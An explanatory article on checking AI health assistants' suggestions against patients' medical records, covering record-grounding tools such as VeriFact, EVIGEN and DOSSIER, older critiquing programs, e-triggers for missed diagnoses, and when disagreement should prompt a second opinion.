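# Checking an AI assistant's medical suggestions against a patient's records, and when to recommend a second opinion

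## The record, the suggestion and the ways they can disagree

AI health assistants are chatbots that answer questions about symptoms, test results and treatment. During 2026, several large companies let patients in the United States connect such an assistant to their health records, which include the notes, test results, medication lists and coded diagnoses that clinics and hospitals store. A connected assistant can take last month's blood count into account when a patient asks about tiredness. It can also suggest something that the patient's doctors never considered or that contradicts what they wrote.

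A consistency check is an automated test of whether the assistant's suggestion agrees with the patient's record. A suggestion is any diagnosis, test, treatment or level of urgency that the assistant proposes to a patient or clinician. The designers of the check have to decide beforehand what the software will do when the two disagree. It might withhold the answer, show it with a warning, or make a referral to a human clinician. That clinician may give a second opinion, which is a fresh judgement on someone else's diagnosis or plan.

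The check covers only whether the advice matches the record, not whether either is correct.

### What a record contains

Many people contribute to a patient's record, and usually nobody is responsible for making their entries consistent. Doctors and nurses write visit notes, mostly in free text. Laboratories send test results, each with a date and a normal range, and radiologists write reports on scans. Clinicians add to the problem list (a running list of the patient's conditions), the medication list and the allergy list, and some of those entries are based only on what the patient told a nurse or ticked on a form. Professional coders, or the clinicians themselves, translate diagnoses and procedures into the standard codes that insurers require before they pay.

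Parts of the record also go out of date at different speeds. A potassium level describes only the morning it was measured, while an entry on the problem list stays until someone deletes it, which may never happen. A busy doctor can also copy last year's note into this year's, old findings included. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) warns users that a medication can stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it.

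It is harder to tell from a record how certain a diagnosis is than how old it is. A documented diagnosis is any diagnosis written in the record, correct or not, and the same diagnosis can rest on very different amounts of evidence. A doctor who writes "possible pneumonia" may only be explaining why they ordered an X-ray. A discharge diagnosis, which a hospital doctor writes at the end of a stay, usually rests on more evidence, because by then the team has days of observation and results that weren't available at admission. But it mainly explains that one stay, and some results arrive after the patient has gone home.

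A billing code can make a suspected diagnosis look confirmed. US coding rules ask outpatient clinics to code the symptom when a diagnosis is only suspected. But for hospital inpatients, with a few exceptions, coders may code a diagnosis that is still "probable" at discharge as if the doctors had confirmed it. Software that reads the code without the accompanying note can't tell that the diagnosis was uncertain.

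### How assistants came to read records

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, opening it first to a small group of early users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space inside ChatGPT where people could connect medical records, Apple Health and apps such as MyFitnessPal. The records came through b.well, which runs a network of US health data. OpenAI said the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and was meant to support clinicians' care, not replace it.

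On 23 July OpenAI began opening the feature to all logged-in US adults, on free and paid plans. Users can now connect Apple Health, supported US hospital systems, the laboratory-testing company Function Health, and One Medical, Amazon's chain of primary-care clinics. OpenAI found that people with access had more than 70% of their health conversations outside the separate space, so ChatGPT can now use a connected record in any conversation, including one about where to eat, if the user permits it.

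The usage figures for AI health questions are large, but none of them measures how many people have connected a medical record. OpenAI reported that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness in January, and over 300 million in July. The January count was worldwide, while the record connection works only in the United States. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) gave a daily figure of more than 40 million. Microsoft counts questions instead of people, and claims more than 50 million a day across its products (Fortune, 2026). TechTarget's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT Health to all adult U.S. users* cites a survey by the health-policy organisation KFF, which found that 29% of US adults use AI for medical questions, up from 17% two years earlier.

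Competitors arrived within weeks:

- Anthropic announced a record connection for its assistant Claude on 11 January, Fortune reported, through HealthEx, a startup that gathers a patient's electronic records in one place. Anthropic offers it to US subscribers on its paid Pro and Max plans.
- Amazon had first offered its Health AI only to One Medical members, and began a wider US rollout on 10 March, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Scales Health AI Assistant to All US Customers*.
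- Microsoft announced Copilot Health two days later. It also finds records through HealthEx, whose network, by the account in Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*, includes more than 50,000 US provider organisations but not every provider.
- Google said on 17 March that US preview users of its Fitbit health coach would be able to link lab results, medications and visit history from the following month, as Thng (2026), in *Get a fuller picture with Fitbit's personal health coach*, set out.
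- Epic, which makes the patient portal MyChart, built an assistant called Emmie into the portal itself. Epic's *Community Health Network Adopts Emmie, an AI Assistant in MyChart* (2026) describes its answers as grounded in the patient's chart.

Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, runs an app library with a category for conversational AI. The library's entry for *Copilot Health* lists health records and lab results among the data the app uses.

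An assistant may not receive the whole record. The connector described on Anthropic's *HealthEx* page has separate tools for fetching conditions, medications, lab results, vital signs, allergies, immunisations and care plans. It has no separate tool for visit notes, where doctors tend to write down their doubts, though its two general tools may reach them. Amazon lists clinical notes among the things Health AI can read. The time span can also vary. In an account that Epic published, the chief information officer of one hospital system says Emmie has the last 12 months of test results, while the surrounding text describes it as drawing on the patient's entire history. If an assistant can see only 12 months of results, a check that relies on it will miss anything older.

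The patient can also change the copy. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), users may mark a condition as no longer current or add a missing one, and these edits change their ChatGPT profile but not the provider's record. If a patient deletes "asthma" from the profile, the two no longer match, so anyone checking a suggestion needs to know which version they are reading.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all state that their products are not for diagnosis, and Amazon adds the qualifier "without the support of a care provider". Yet Microsoft also invites people to ask what their symptoms might mean, and an honest answer will often name a disease. Microsoft tells users to consult a professional if an answer differs from what a provider has already told them, which leaves the patient to notice the difference. Amazon directs customers to a human provider when Health AI is uncertain about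 a clinical recommendation, but this doesn't help a patient when the assistant is confident and wrong.

### What a suggestion is made of

In an invented example, a 58-year-old patient's problem list includes asthma, and a visit note mentions swollen ankles. The laboratory results show a raised blood level of BNP (B-type natriuretic peptide, a hormone the heart releases under strain). The patient asks an assistant why they have started to get breathless when climbing stairs. The assistant answers that the swelling and the raised BNP together could point to heart failure, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs. It advises seeing a doctor within days and asking about an ultrasound scan of the heart.

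That answer contains three kinds of statement. "Your BNP was raised" is a fact about the patient. Software can check it against the value and date of the laboratory result and mark it as supported or not. A claim is a single statement, taken from a longer text, that can be true or false. Grounding means tying each claim about the patient to a passage or value in the record in this way.

"BNP rises when the heart is under strain" is a general medical claim, so it has to be tested against the medical literature, not the patient's record. General claims can mislead by what they leave out. BNP also rises with age, with kidney disease and with some disturbances of heart rhythm. An assistant that treated a raised BNP as proof of heart failure would be making a medical mistake, even if every fact it cited about the patient matched the record.

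"See a doctor within days" is a recommendation, so no entry in the record makes it true or false. Whether it is good advice depends on how likely heart failure is, how much harm a delay would do, and how much trouble the visit would cause. The proposed diagnosis, "You may have heart failure," is also a judgment, though it is phrased like a fact about the patient. The assistant inferred it from the recorded facts and the general claims, and the record can confirm it only if a clinician has already reached the same conclusion.

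So a check can directly test only the facts about the patient. The record can still provide indirect evidence about the rest of the suggestion. For example, a normal heart scan from last week would make heart failure look much less likely, and an allergy entry can rule out a drug. But a person or model has to use medical reasoning to connect the entry to the advice, and that reasoning can be wrong.

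The patient's case also shows that "disagree" has more than one meaning. In a conflict, the record contains something incompatible with the claim, as when the assistant tells the patient that they have no history of lung disease but the problem list includes asthma. In a gap, the record neither supports nor contradicts the claim. The heart failure claim is strictly a gap, because a person can have both heart failure and asthma, and nothing in this record rules heart failure out.

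The two diagnoses do compete, though, as explanations of the same breathlessness. Both conditions can cause wheezing, and the doctor who first wrote "asthma" may have confirmed it with breathing tests or may have guessed from the wheeze. The entry looks the same either way. A check will flag the suggestion only if it covers rival explanations as well as strict conflicts, and it will then flag a great many other suggestions too.

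Some disagreements arise because the assistant was missing information. Jordan Dale, a hospital physician and chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist, described such cases to Benton (2026), in *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*. Patients came to him with a different diagnosis from an AI tool. When he looked at what they had typed, he found they had left out their full medication list, or he asked whether a certain movement made the pain go away. A connected record may well supply the medication list, which could change the answer for the invented patient because some common blood-pressure drugs make ankles swell. The record is much less likely to show whether the breathlessness gets worse when the patient lies flat, unless a clinician has already asked.

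### Agreement, disagreement and error

Records contain mistakes, so the meaning of a check's result depends on whether the relevant entry is correct. In the table, a rival explanation counts as a disagreement.

| | The record is right | The record is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The suggestion agrees with the record** | The advice starts from true facts about the patient. It can still be bad advice, and the check gives no warning of that. | The assistant repeats the error. The patient now hears it from what look like two separate sources, and the check raises no flag. |
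| **The suggestion disagrees with the record** | The assistant has misread or invented something, or it has noticed a further condition that nobody has recorded. The patient may face needless worry and tests, or may get a useful warning. | The disagreement is a chance to correct the record, if someone follows it up. The suggestion may be wrong as well. |

Checking the suggestion against the patient's records shows whether the two agree, but it can't show whether the suggestion is correct, and most of what matters to the patient depends on that.

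Suppose the 58-year-old does not have asthma, and the breathlessness comes from a heart problem. An assistant that relied on the asthma entry would suggest an inhaler review, and the suggestion would pass the check. Amazon advertises Health AI with a similar case, in which a patient with asthma develops a cough in flu season. The assistant uses the recorded diagnosis, medications and past flare-ups to choose its follow-up questions. This is sensible if the diagnosis is correct, but if it is wrong, the history that was meant to make the answer safer steers the questions away from the real illness.

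Now suppose the patient has both asthma and heart failure. The record is right about the asthma but incomplete, and the assistant's rival explanation, heart failure, is also right. If every disagreement with the record were treated as the assistant's mistake, this patient would miss a timely warning. But some disagreements arise from invented facts or misread laboratory values, so treating them all as discoveries would send people to the doctor unnecessarily.

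There are four main views of what the check is for and who should get a referral. The first is that every statement about the patient must be traceable to the record. The second is that the assistant should form its own diagnosis and only then compare it with the record. The third is that referral should depend on expected harm, and the fourth is that a clinician should review every suggestion. They differ on four questions: how often the check itself is wrong, whether agreement with the record shows that the advice is right, which is right when the assistant and the record disagree, and whether acting on disagreement helps patients.

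## The view that every statement about the patient must be traceable to the record

An assistant that reads a patient's record can still get the patient's history wrong, for example by stating a drug dose that no doctor prescribed or mentioning an operation that never took place. People who hold the traceability view think an assistant should state a fact about a patient only if a passage or value in the record supports it, and they want software to catch unsupported statements before anyone acts on them. Most of the research behind this rule deals with AI-written hospital documents, not advice to patients, but the same kind of check could run on a chatbot's answer.

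Suppose the assistant had told the 58-year-old from the earlier example that heart failure was likely "given your heart attack in 2019", but the patient had never had one. Heart attacks can lead to heart failure, so a cardiologist who read the answer without the record would have no reason to doubt it. The patient might repeat it at the next appointment, and a nurse might then add it to the record.

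Finding the mistake means searching the record, which is slow. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which intensive-care clinicians spent an average of 15 minutes reviewing the record of a typical new patient, and 25 minutes on a complex one. Checking a text line by line takes longer. For *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians compared thousands of statements with patients' notes, which took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label. At that pace, checking an answer containing 20 facts would take about 50 minutes. Software is much faster. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI graders in healthcare, describes a model that graded a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes.

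Clinicians may also skip checking the AI's statements against the record. HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) reports that safety researchers worry clinicians won't be diligent about catching errors in AI-written visit notes, and that future doctors will rely on bad information as a result.

The record is also already available when the assistant answers, if the patient has connected it. The right diagnosis may still be unknown at that point, and a second doctor's opinion takes time and money. Textbooks describe diseases, but they don't record whether this particular patient had a heart attack. The software can at least compare the answer with the patient's record.

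Some AI systems invent patient facts more often than others. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot in a Stanford hospital unit, where physicians gave safety feedback on 100 AI-written summaries. They reported hallucinations (invented content) in 2% of the summaries and inaccuracies in 20%, and rated 88% as having no potential for harm. The system already cross-checked its drafts against the notes and added citations, so the low hallucination rate may be partly due to the kind of checking that the traceability view recommends.

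### How VeriFact checks a text

Chung and colleagues at Stanford built VeriFact, a check of this kind with an unusually detailed public test. They released a preprint in January 2025, and *NEJM AI* published the final paper that December. They tested it on the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay.

The software first cuts the text into passages of up to about 100 words, and then into single statements. For the second step, Chung and colleagues compared splitting each passage into sentences with having a language model rewrite it as atomic claims, which are short sentences that each state one thing about one subject. "The patient has asthma and takes lisinopril" would become two atomic claims, so the drug would be checked separately from the diagnosis. The same text gave about 2.2 times as many atomic claims as sentences.

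Rewriting can also introduce mistakes. One summary listed several tests, including an ultrasound scan of the heart, that together showed no sign of various problems, one of which was an infection around the eyes. The model turned this into a claim that the heart scan had shown no infection around the eyes, which a heart scan can neither detect nor rule out.

VeriFact then splits the patient's notes the same way. It stores the resulting statements, which the researchers call facts, in a searchable database along with the type of note, the type of author and the time. For each claim, the software searches the database for facts with a similar meaning or the same words, and a second model ranks the results by relevance. The best versions retrieved 50 facts per claim from the patient's whole record, not only from the latest stay. Accuracy was still rising at 50, the most the researchers' hardware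 allowed. The number matters because a true claim will look unsupported if the search misses the only note that mentions it.

Finally, a judge model, meaning a language model that compares a claim with evidence, reads the claim and the retrieved facts. It gives the claim one of three labels and writes a reason:

- *Supported* means that the record fully supports the claim.
- *Not Supported* means that the record contradicts the claim or supports only part of it.
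- *Not Addressed* means that the record does not mention the matter.

In one of the researchers' examples, a model-written summary said that doctors had put a 77-year-old man on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. According to the nurses' notes, he needed the tube for a procedure. The judge labelled the claim Not Supported and gave that reason. A doctor skimming the summary would probably have accepted the claim, because the man did have septic shock and a breathing tube, and only the link between them was wrong.

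In the same example, the judge labeled the summary's mention of a history of cardiomyopathy (disease of the heart muscle) Not Supported. Its stated reason was that the retrieved facts did not mention the condition, so by the definitions above the right label was Not Addressed. Even when applied correctly, the two labels don't exactly match the distinction between conflicts and gaps. Not Addressed corresponds to a gap, but Not Supported covers both real conflicts and claims that are only half right.

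### How closely its labels match clinicians' labels

For the test, Chung and colleagues drew 100 patients at random from the suitable cases in MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital with patients' names removed. Each patient had a summary written by a doctor, and the researchers had a language model write a second one from the notes. Together the summaries gave 13,290 statements. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the dataset that matches the final paper, has 13,070 statements.

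Three clinicians labelled each statement without knowing whether a person or a model had written it, and the majority label became the consensus. When all three chose different labels, as happened for 478 statements, additional clinicians decided the label. The preprint's results for the model-written summaries were as follows.

| Unit | Agreement between two clinicians | Agreement between VeriFact and the consensus |
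|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |

HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives the final paper's headline figure as 93.2% for VeriFact, against 88.5% for clinicians. The preprint's abstract compares VeriFact's 92.7% for sentences with clinicians' 88.5% for atomic claims, and suggests that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician at checking text against a patient's record. When both figures are for atomic claims, VeriFact leads by only 0.3 percentage points.

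Another problem with the comparison is that the two columns measure different things. The clinicians' figure measures agreement between two individuals, so a mistake by either one lowers it. VeriFact's figure measures the software's agreement with a majority vote, which has already removed many individual mistakes.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are only two labels, each clinician labels 94% of atomic claims correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Two clinicians would then agree on about 89% of claims, which is close to the measured rate. A majority of three would be right on about 99%, so a fourth clinician of the same skill would match the majority on about 93%. VeriFact matched it on 88.8%. For sentences, the same calculation gives about 90% for the fourth clinician, compared with 92.7% for VeriFact. Real mistakes tend to cluster on the hard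 statements, which would lower the fourth clinician's scores somewhat. VeriFact is therefore probably in the same range as a single clinician, but the test doesn't show that it is better.

High overall agreement is also easier to reach when most statements are true. The model wrote its summaries from the same notes that VeriFact searched, so the record supported most of what it wrote. A check is needed to catch the unsupported statements, but the clinicians often disagreed about which those were. On statements that at least one of the three had labelled Not Supported, pairs of clinicians agreed only 31 to 34% of the time.

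That figure sounds worse than it is, because the way the statements were selected lowers it. The group excludes statements that all three clinicians labelled Supported, so it leaves out most of the easy cases and includes every stray label. If two clinicians label a statement Supported and one labels it Not Supported, only one of the three pairs of clinicians agrees, which gives 33%. A group made up entirely of such statements would score 33% even if every Not Supported label were a misclick.

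The figure is still informative. If all three clinicians had chosen Not Supported on half the statements in the group and split two to one on the rest, agreement would have been 67%. The group contains 3,402 statements, which must include the 478 on which all three labels differed. These numbers imply that the three clinicians were unanimous on only about 4 to 8% of the group. So when one clinician thought the notes didn't support a statement, at least one of the other two nearly always chose a different label. Some of them may have missed a note. Others may have disagreed about how much support is enough, since a half-right claim counts as Not Supported. Either way, the consensus is least secure on the statements that a warning system would need to flag.

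VeriFact did less well on summaries written by doctors. The doctors knew things that were not in the notes, from bedside conversations or from other wards whose notes MIMIC-III lacks. Clinicians agreed with one another on 73.3% of the atomic claims from these summaries and 66.6% of the sentences. VeriFact tended to assign Not Supported where the clinicians had assigned Not Addressed. Even after the researchers merged those two labels, it matched the consensus on only 79.2% of atomic claims and 78.5% of sentences.

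This result may better indicate how the check would work on a health chatbot. A chatbot's answer draws on what the patient has just typed as well as on the record, so it too contains facts that the notes lack. The 92.7% figure may not carry over to chatbots.

### Quotations, rules and database queries

A judge model is also a language model, so it can make the same sorts of mistakes as the model it checks. In VeriFact's preprint, the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote, split and judged the summaries. Because of this risk, other researchers have tried to use ordinary software for part of the work, since its results are easier to predict.

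The simplest way to make statements traceable is to require the model to quote the record. *EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Duke University that predicts a patient's risk of an outcome, such as an autism diagnosis or death within a year, and explains the prediction. In the test, each explanation had five factors, and for each one the model had to copy a passage from the record word for word and name the note it came from. Software then searched that note for the passage by matching the text, which requires no judgement about meaning. Separately, a judge model checked whether the reasoning followed from the quotation and added no new facts. An explanation counted as faithful only if it passed all 22 checks.

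Copying accurately from a long record was hard. When GPT-4o-mini used the full record to explain a patient's risk of death, its citations and quotations all passed in only 24.9% of explanations. The figure rose to 72.9% when Li and colleagues first selected a handful of relevant passages for it. Across four models and three prediction tasks, between 26.7% and 68.3% of the system's explanations passed every check. An explanation fails if any one check fails, so these rates understate how often individual checks succeed. If the 22 checks were independent, a 68% pass rate would mean that each one succeeded about 98% of the time.

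Matching quotations reliably exposes invented passages, but not real passages that mislead. For example, "history of asthma" matches a note that reads "no history of asthma". The judge in the test was given only the explanation, not the record, so it couldn't have detected the missing "no" or a later note that withdrew the diagnosis. A prediction can also be wrong even when its quotations are accurate. Given one child who later received an autism diagnosis and one who did not, the system ranked the first as the higher risk about 73% of the time. Li and colleagues warn that reviewers may put too much trust in a "fluent, well-cited, yet incorrect rationale".

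Rules can handle some of the cases that quotation misses. Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, split each statement into a medical item, the claim made about it, a value and a time. "Metoprolol 50 mg daily on discharge" has all four parts. Their software finds the most similar statement in the record and uses fixed rules to check, among other things, whether the numbers match, the times fit and one statement negates the other. This should catch a wrong dose or a missing "no". The same input always gives the same result, so an auditor can follow how the software reached it.

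On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, 89% of the checker's positive results were correct (its precision), and it found 82% of the actual positives (its recall). Clinicians had reviewed the extracted statements beforehand, which would not happen with a patient's chatbot.

The method also compares each statement with only one item in the record. This works for a dose but not for a claim such as "your kidney function has worsened since spring", which depends on several results. And because the software always picks the closest match, it has no separate label for statements the record doesn't address. In an example from Zeba and colleagues, the software pairs a statement about antibiotics with an entry about a scan because the record contains nothing closer. The pair fails the rules, so the statement is labelled "Not Supported", just as it would be if the record contradicted it.

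Database queries are the older way to handle numbers and dates. In DOSSIER, a language model turns a claim into a query that ordinary database software runs on the patient's tables of vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and admissions. For the claim "the patient was given a vasodilator at least twice", the query finds every dose of a drug that widens blood vessels, and the software counts the rows. A separate database of medical knowledge links the word "vasodilator" to the names of particular drugs. A doctor can inspect the rows as proof. The language model receives the claim and the column headings but never the patient's data, which protects privacy and prevents the model from inventing a result.

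DOSSIER gave the right answer (true, false or not enough information) for 75.1% of 4,250 claims, all of which Zhang and colleagues had generated from 20 templates. It used Claude 2, a language model that is now several generations old, and a newer one might well write better queries. Two other limits come from the system's design. It can't read notes, and it returns "not enough information" whenever a query finds no rows, so it can refute the claim that a patient has never taken a blood thinner but can't confirm it.

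A designer could use these methods together, checking laboratory values and drug doses with a query, requiring quotations for anything from a visit note, and having a judge model check claims that combine several entries.

### The invented patient's answer, claim by claim

Under VeriFact's definitions, the parts of the assistant's original answer to the 58-year-old, which suggested heart failure, would fare roughly like this.

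| Statement | What the search would find | Label |
|---|---|---|
| You have had swollen ankles. | The visit note | Supported |
| Your BNP was raised. | The laboratory result, if the software searches results as well as notes | Supported |
| You get breathless climbing stairs. | Nothing, because the patient has only just said so | Not Addressed |
| BNP rises when the heart is under strain. | Nothing, because the statement isn't about this patient | Not Addressed |
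| You may have heart failure. | The swelling and the BNP, but no such diagnosis | Not Addressed, on a strict reading |
| See a doctor within days. | Nothing that could make it true or false | None |
| Ask about an ultrasound scan of the heart. | Nothing that could make it true or false | None |

The suggestion depends on the two supported facts, so checking them is useful here. If the assistant had misread a normal BNP as raised, the case for heart failure would have lost its main support, and the software would have had a good chance of detecting the error. However, VeriFact's test used only written notes, so a designer would have to add the laboratory tables or run a query on them.

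The breathlessness is real and is the reason for the conversation, but it gets the same Not Addressed label as an invented heart attack would, because the record mentions neither. Chung and colleagues accept that a Not Addressed statement may be either a hallucination or new information. In a hospital, the doctor who wrote the note can say which it is. A chatbot could separate the breathlessness from the heart attack by treating the conversation as a second source and marking such facts as "you told me this", but VeriFact has no such step.

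The general statement about BNP needs a separate check against medical texts. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that splits a medical answer into atomic facts, compares each with passages from reference texts, and rewrites the false ones, for up to three rounds.

"You may have heart failure" is the hardest statement to classify. According to Chung and colleagues, VeriFact can assess statements that require a clinical interpretation of several entries. A judge model might therefore label this one Supported because swelling and a raised BNP fit heart failure. That label would look like a fact check but would be a second language model's medical opinion. A stricter judge would label the statement Not Addressed because no clinician has written the diagnosis down. Both readings are defensible, and the result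 the patient sees would depend on which one the designer intended.

Chung and colleagues class instructions and questions as invalid for checking, so the advice to see a doctor within days should get no label. Instructions, questions, and vague or incomplete fragments made up 19.8% of the sentences in the doctors' summaries. They made up 0.4% of the atomic claims from the same summaries, because the model had rewritten nearly everything as a statement.

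Rewriting doesn't help with advice, however. "The patient should see a doctor within days" is phrased as a statement but is still a recommendation. Even a note that reads "return in six months" wouldn't make it false, since the doctor who wrote the note hadn't heard about the breathlessness. A judge model that must assign one of three labels will label the recommendation anyway, so the software should set recommendations aside before they reach the judge.

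The answer also never mentions asthma, which is in the record and could explain the breathlessness. The table doesn't include this omission because VeriFact checks only the statements that a text contains. In the Stanford pilot, physicians reported omissions in 25% of the summaries, more often than inaccuracies or inventions, and the missing material included competing diagnoses. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a paper on evaluating AI-written summaries, counts omissions as errors, alongside invented and contradictory statements. To catch omissions, the software would have to start from the record and determine which entries the answer should have mentioned, and that takes medical judgement.

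### What the check assumes about the record

All these checks treat the record as true. Chung and colleagues acknowledge this and describe some of the consequences. A patient who is new to a hospital has few notes there, so VeriFact will label much of an accurate text "Not Addressed". If a doctor corrects a wrong diagnosis, the older notes that contain it remain in the database, and the search can still retrieve the error as fact.

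Defenders of the traceability view reply that the check is meant to test only faithfulness to the record, which means whether the record supports every statement in a text, and not whether those statements are correct. Li and colleagues define faithfulness in much the same way.

The reply is fair, and keeping the two questions separate has practical benefits. If an answer fails the check, the developer can first look for a fault in the assistant or the check. If it passes but later proves wrong, the fault is probably in the record or the medical reasoning. Tracing a claim to its source can also help correct the record. A patient who sees that "asthma" comes from a single note reading "wheeze, possible asthma" can ask whether anyone confirmed it with breathing tests.

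But the reply also limits what anyone can conclude when an assistant's statements pass the check. VeriFact reports the percentage of statements that are Supported. A clinician may understand what "90% supported" means, but a patient could easily think the advice is 90% likely to be right.

The narrower purpose also affects who gets a referral. Chung and colleagues suggest that software could use the scores to reject and revise a text before a clinician sees it. That is sensible for the invented heart attack, because the assistant can delete the sentence without sending anyone to a doctor. For the 58-year-old's actual answer, the record supports the facts that the check covers, so the check gives no reason either to refer the patient or not to. If a designer applied the rule to diagnoses as well as facts, the assistant would have to remove "you may have heart failure", because nobody has recorded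 it, and could never suggest a diagnosis that the patient's doctors had missed.

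## The view that the assistant should form its own diagnosis and then compare

One way to catch a diagnosis the doctors missed is to have the assistant work out its own from the symptoms and test results before showing it the doctors' conclusions. People who favour this approach think a disagreement with the record may be the most useful thing the assistant produces.

Wrong diagnoses are common enough to make the idea worth trying. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports errors in 15% of adult medical inpatients, though it used a broad definition. A US study with similar methods found 7%. A common failure was that nobody considered the correct diagnosis.

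Agreement with the recorded diagnosis is also stronger evidence when the assistant hasn't seen that diagnosis. If the assistant answers "asthma" after reading it on the problem list, its answer adds no evidence, but if it reaches asthma from a wheeze that comes and goes and an abnormal breathing test, the findings at least suggest asthma without the label.

### Programs that criticised the doctor's plan

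The idea of comparing a doctor's decision with a computer's goes back to the 1980s. With early medical programs, the doctor typed in the case and waited for an answer. Van der Lei (1991) recounts in *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records* that critics called this the "Greek oracle" model. In the rival design, the critiquing system, the doctor submitted a plan along with the patient's data, and the program approved it or suggested changes. One such program, HT-Advisor, ran on the American Medical Association's electronic network. Doctors dialled in and entered a patient's details and the blood-pressure treatment they intended to prescribe.

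HyperCritic, which van der Lei and his colleagues built in Rotterdam, eliminated the typing by reading the electronic records of Dutch general practitioners (GPs). That makes it the closest predecessor of an assistant connected to a patient's record. The program first inferred what the GP had done at each visit, such as starting a drug or swapping one for another. It then checked for reasons to avoid the drug, tests that should have come first (such as kidney function before an ACE inhibitor), missing follow-up measurements, and abnormal results that nobody had acted on.

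van der Lei, Musen and colleagues (1991), in *Comparison of computer-aided and human review of general practitioners' management of hypertension*, had HyperCritic and eight physicians review the records of 20 patients, covering 243 visits. The reviews produced 468 comments. At least six of the physicians judged 260 of these correct, and HyperCritic had made 118 of the 260.

The researchers also scored each reviewer by adding sensitivity (the share of valid comments the reviewer made) to specificity (the share of invalid ones the reviewer avoided) and subtracting one. HyperCritic scored 0.62 and the physicians between 0.30 and 0.56. But this score can't exceed the sensitivity, and HyperCritic made only 118 of the 260 valid comments, or 45%. The 0.62 must rest on a different set of comments, presumably just those on matters the program covered.

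HyperCritic did not form its own diagnosis. If the GP had diagnosed essential hypertension (high blood pressure with no identifiable cause) and the routine tests were normal, the program accepted the diagnosis. One patient in the test had just suffered a severe blow to the head, which can raise blood pressure for a while. HyperCritic missed this because its builders had given it the usual tests for high blood pressure, not a list of all its possible causes.

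The records also caused trouble because, according to van der Lei, a record mainly shows "what I did" and seldom "why I did it". If a patient has both high blood pressure and anxiety, a beta-blocker could be for either. In a smaller study, a specialist wrote 48 comments on one GP's treatment of five patients. The GP judged more than half of the comments relevant, and when he didn't, the main reason was that the specialist had misunderstood his aim. The assistant may likewise disagree with a record only because the doctor never wrote down the reason.

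One study, with too few GPs to settle much, suggests that doctors wanted the diagnostic comments that HyperCritic couldn't give. In *Simulating an Integrated Critiquing System* (Kuilboer, van der Lei and colleagues, 1998), four reviewers played the part of the computer and commented on six records of patients with asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The three GPs who had treated these patients valued comments on the diagnostic process most and often strongly disagreed with those about prescriptions.

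### Searching records for missed diagnoses

Electronic triggers, or e-triggers, are rules that search many patients' records for signs of possible diagnostic failures, which HyperCritic did not look for. *A taxonomy of early diagnosis research to guide study design* describes their usual form as an event plus a period in which some action should have followed. For example, a rule might pick out patients with blood in a stool sample and no bowel examination within two months. Someone has to know beforehand which events matter, so the rules can't find a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

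Most of the cases that electronic triggers flag are false alarms. In five children's emergency departments, three triggers flagged 2,937 visits, according to *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers*. Reviewers dismissed 95% of them after a quick look and found missed opportunities in diagnosis in 76, or 2.6%.

The newest version adds language models to sort the flagged cases. Marks, Gibney and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers*, studied 288 cases from nine US hospitals. Some patients had gone home from the emergency department, then returned and been admitted within 72 hours. Others had gone to an ordinary ward and needed intensive care within a day. Physicians read the emergency notes and the records of the hospital stay that followed, and found a missed opportunity for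 diagnosis in 39 cases.

Six models then answered the same question with a yes or no and a probability. Among the returning patients, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 86% of the missed opportunities but also flagged 44% of the other cases. GPT-5 mini flagged cases far less often, and caught only one of the 18 missed opportunities among the intensive-care patients.

Marks and colleagues calculate that the models could have cut the physicians' reading from 24 hours to about 12 while catching at least 80% of the missed opportunities. The calculation uses the best model for each group of patients, with a cut-off chosen on the same cases, so a hospital trying this on new patients should expect worse results.

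These tools don't do what a patient using a chatbot would need. The triggers in this study fire only after the patient has come back or got worse, and the models assessed the doctors' work rather than making their own diagnosis.

### Hiding the diagnosis

An assistant could form its own diagnosis and compare it with the record in five steps:

1. The software removes the documented diagnosis from everything the model will read, including the problem list, the billing codes and any sentence in a note where a doctor names it.
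2. It gives the model what is left: symptoms, examination findings, test results and whatever the patient has typed.
3. The model produces a ranked list of possible diagnoses, with the findings for and against each.
4. The software stores the list, so that the model can't revise it, and then reveals the documented diagnosis.
5. A judge model or a clinician compares the two.

The diagnosis has to stay hidden until step 4 because a model that sees it may adopt it, an effect researchers have measured. Outdated medical guidelines can have a similar effect. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), seven of Google's Gemini models each followed current advice less often when given an outdated guideline than when given none.

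The same study gives some idea of how well models do without being told the diagnosis. On cases that required choosing between possible diagnoses, the strongest models matched the reference answer about 90% of the time or more. But these were invented cases with exact vital signs, full examination findings and a note of which relevant symptoms were absent, and few patients' records are that complete.

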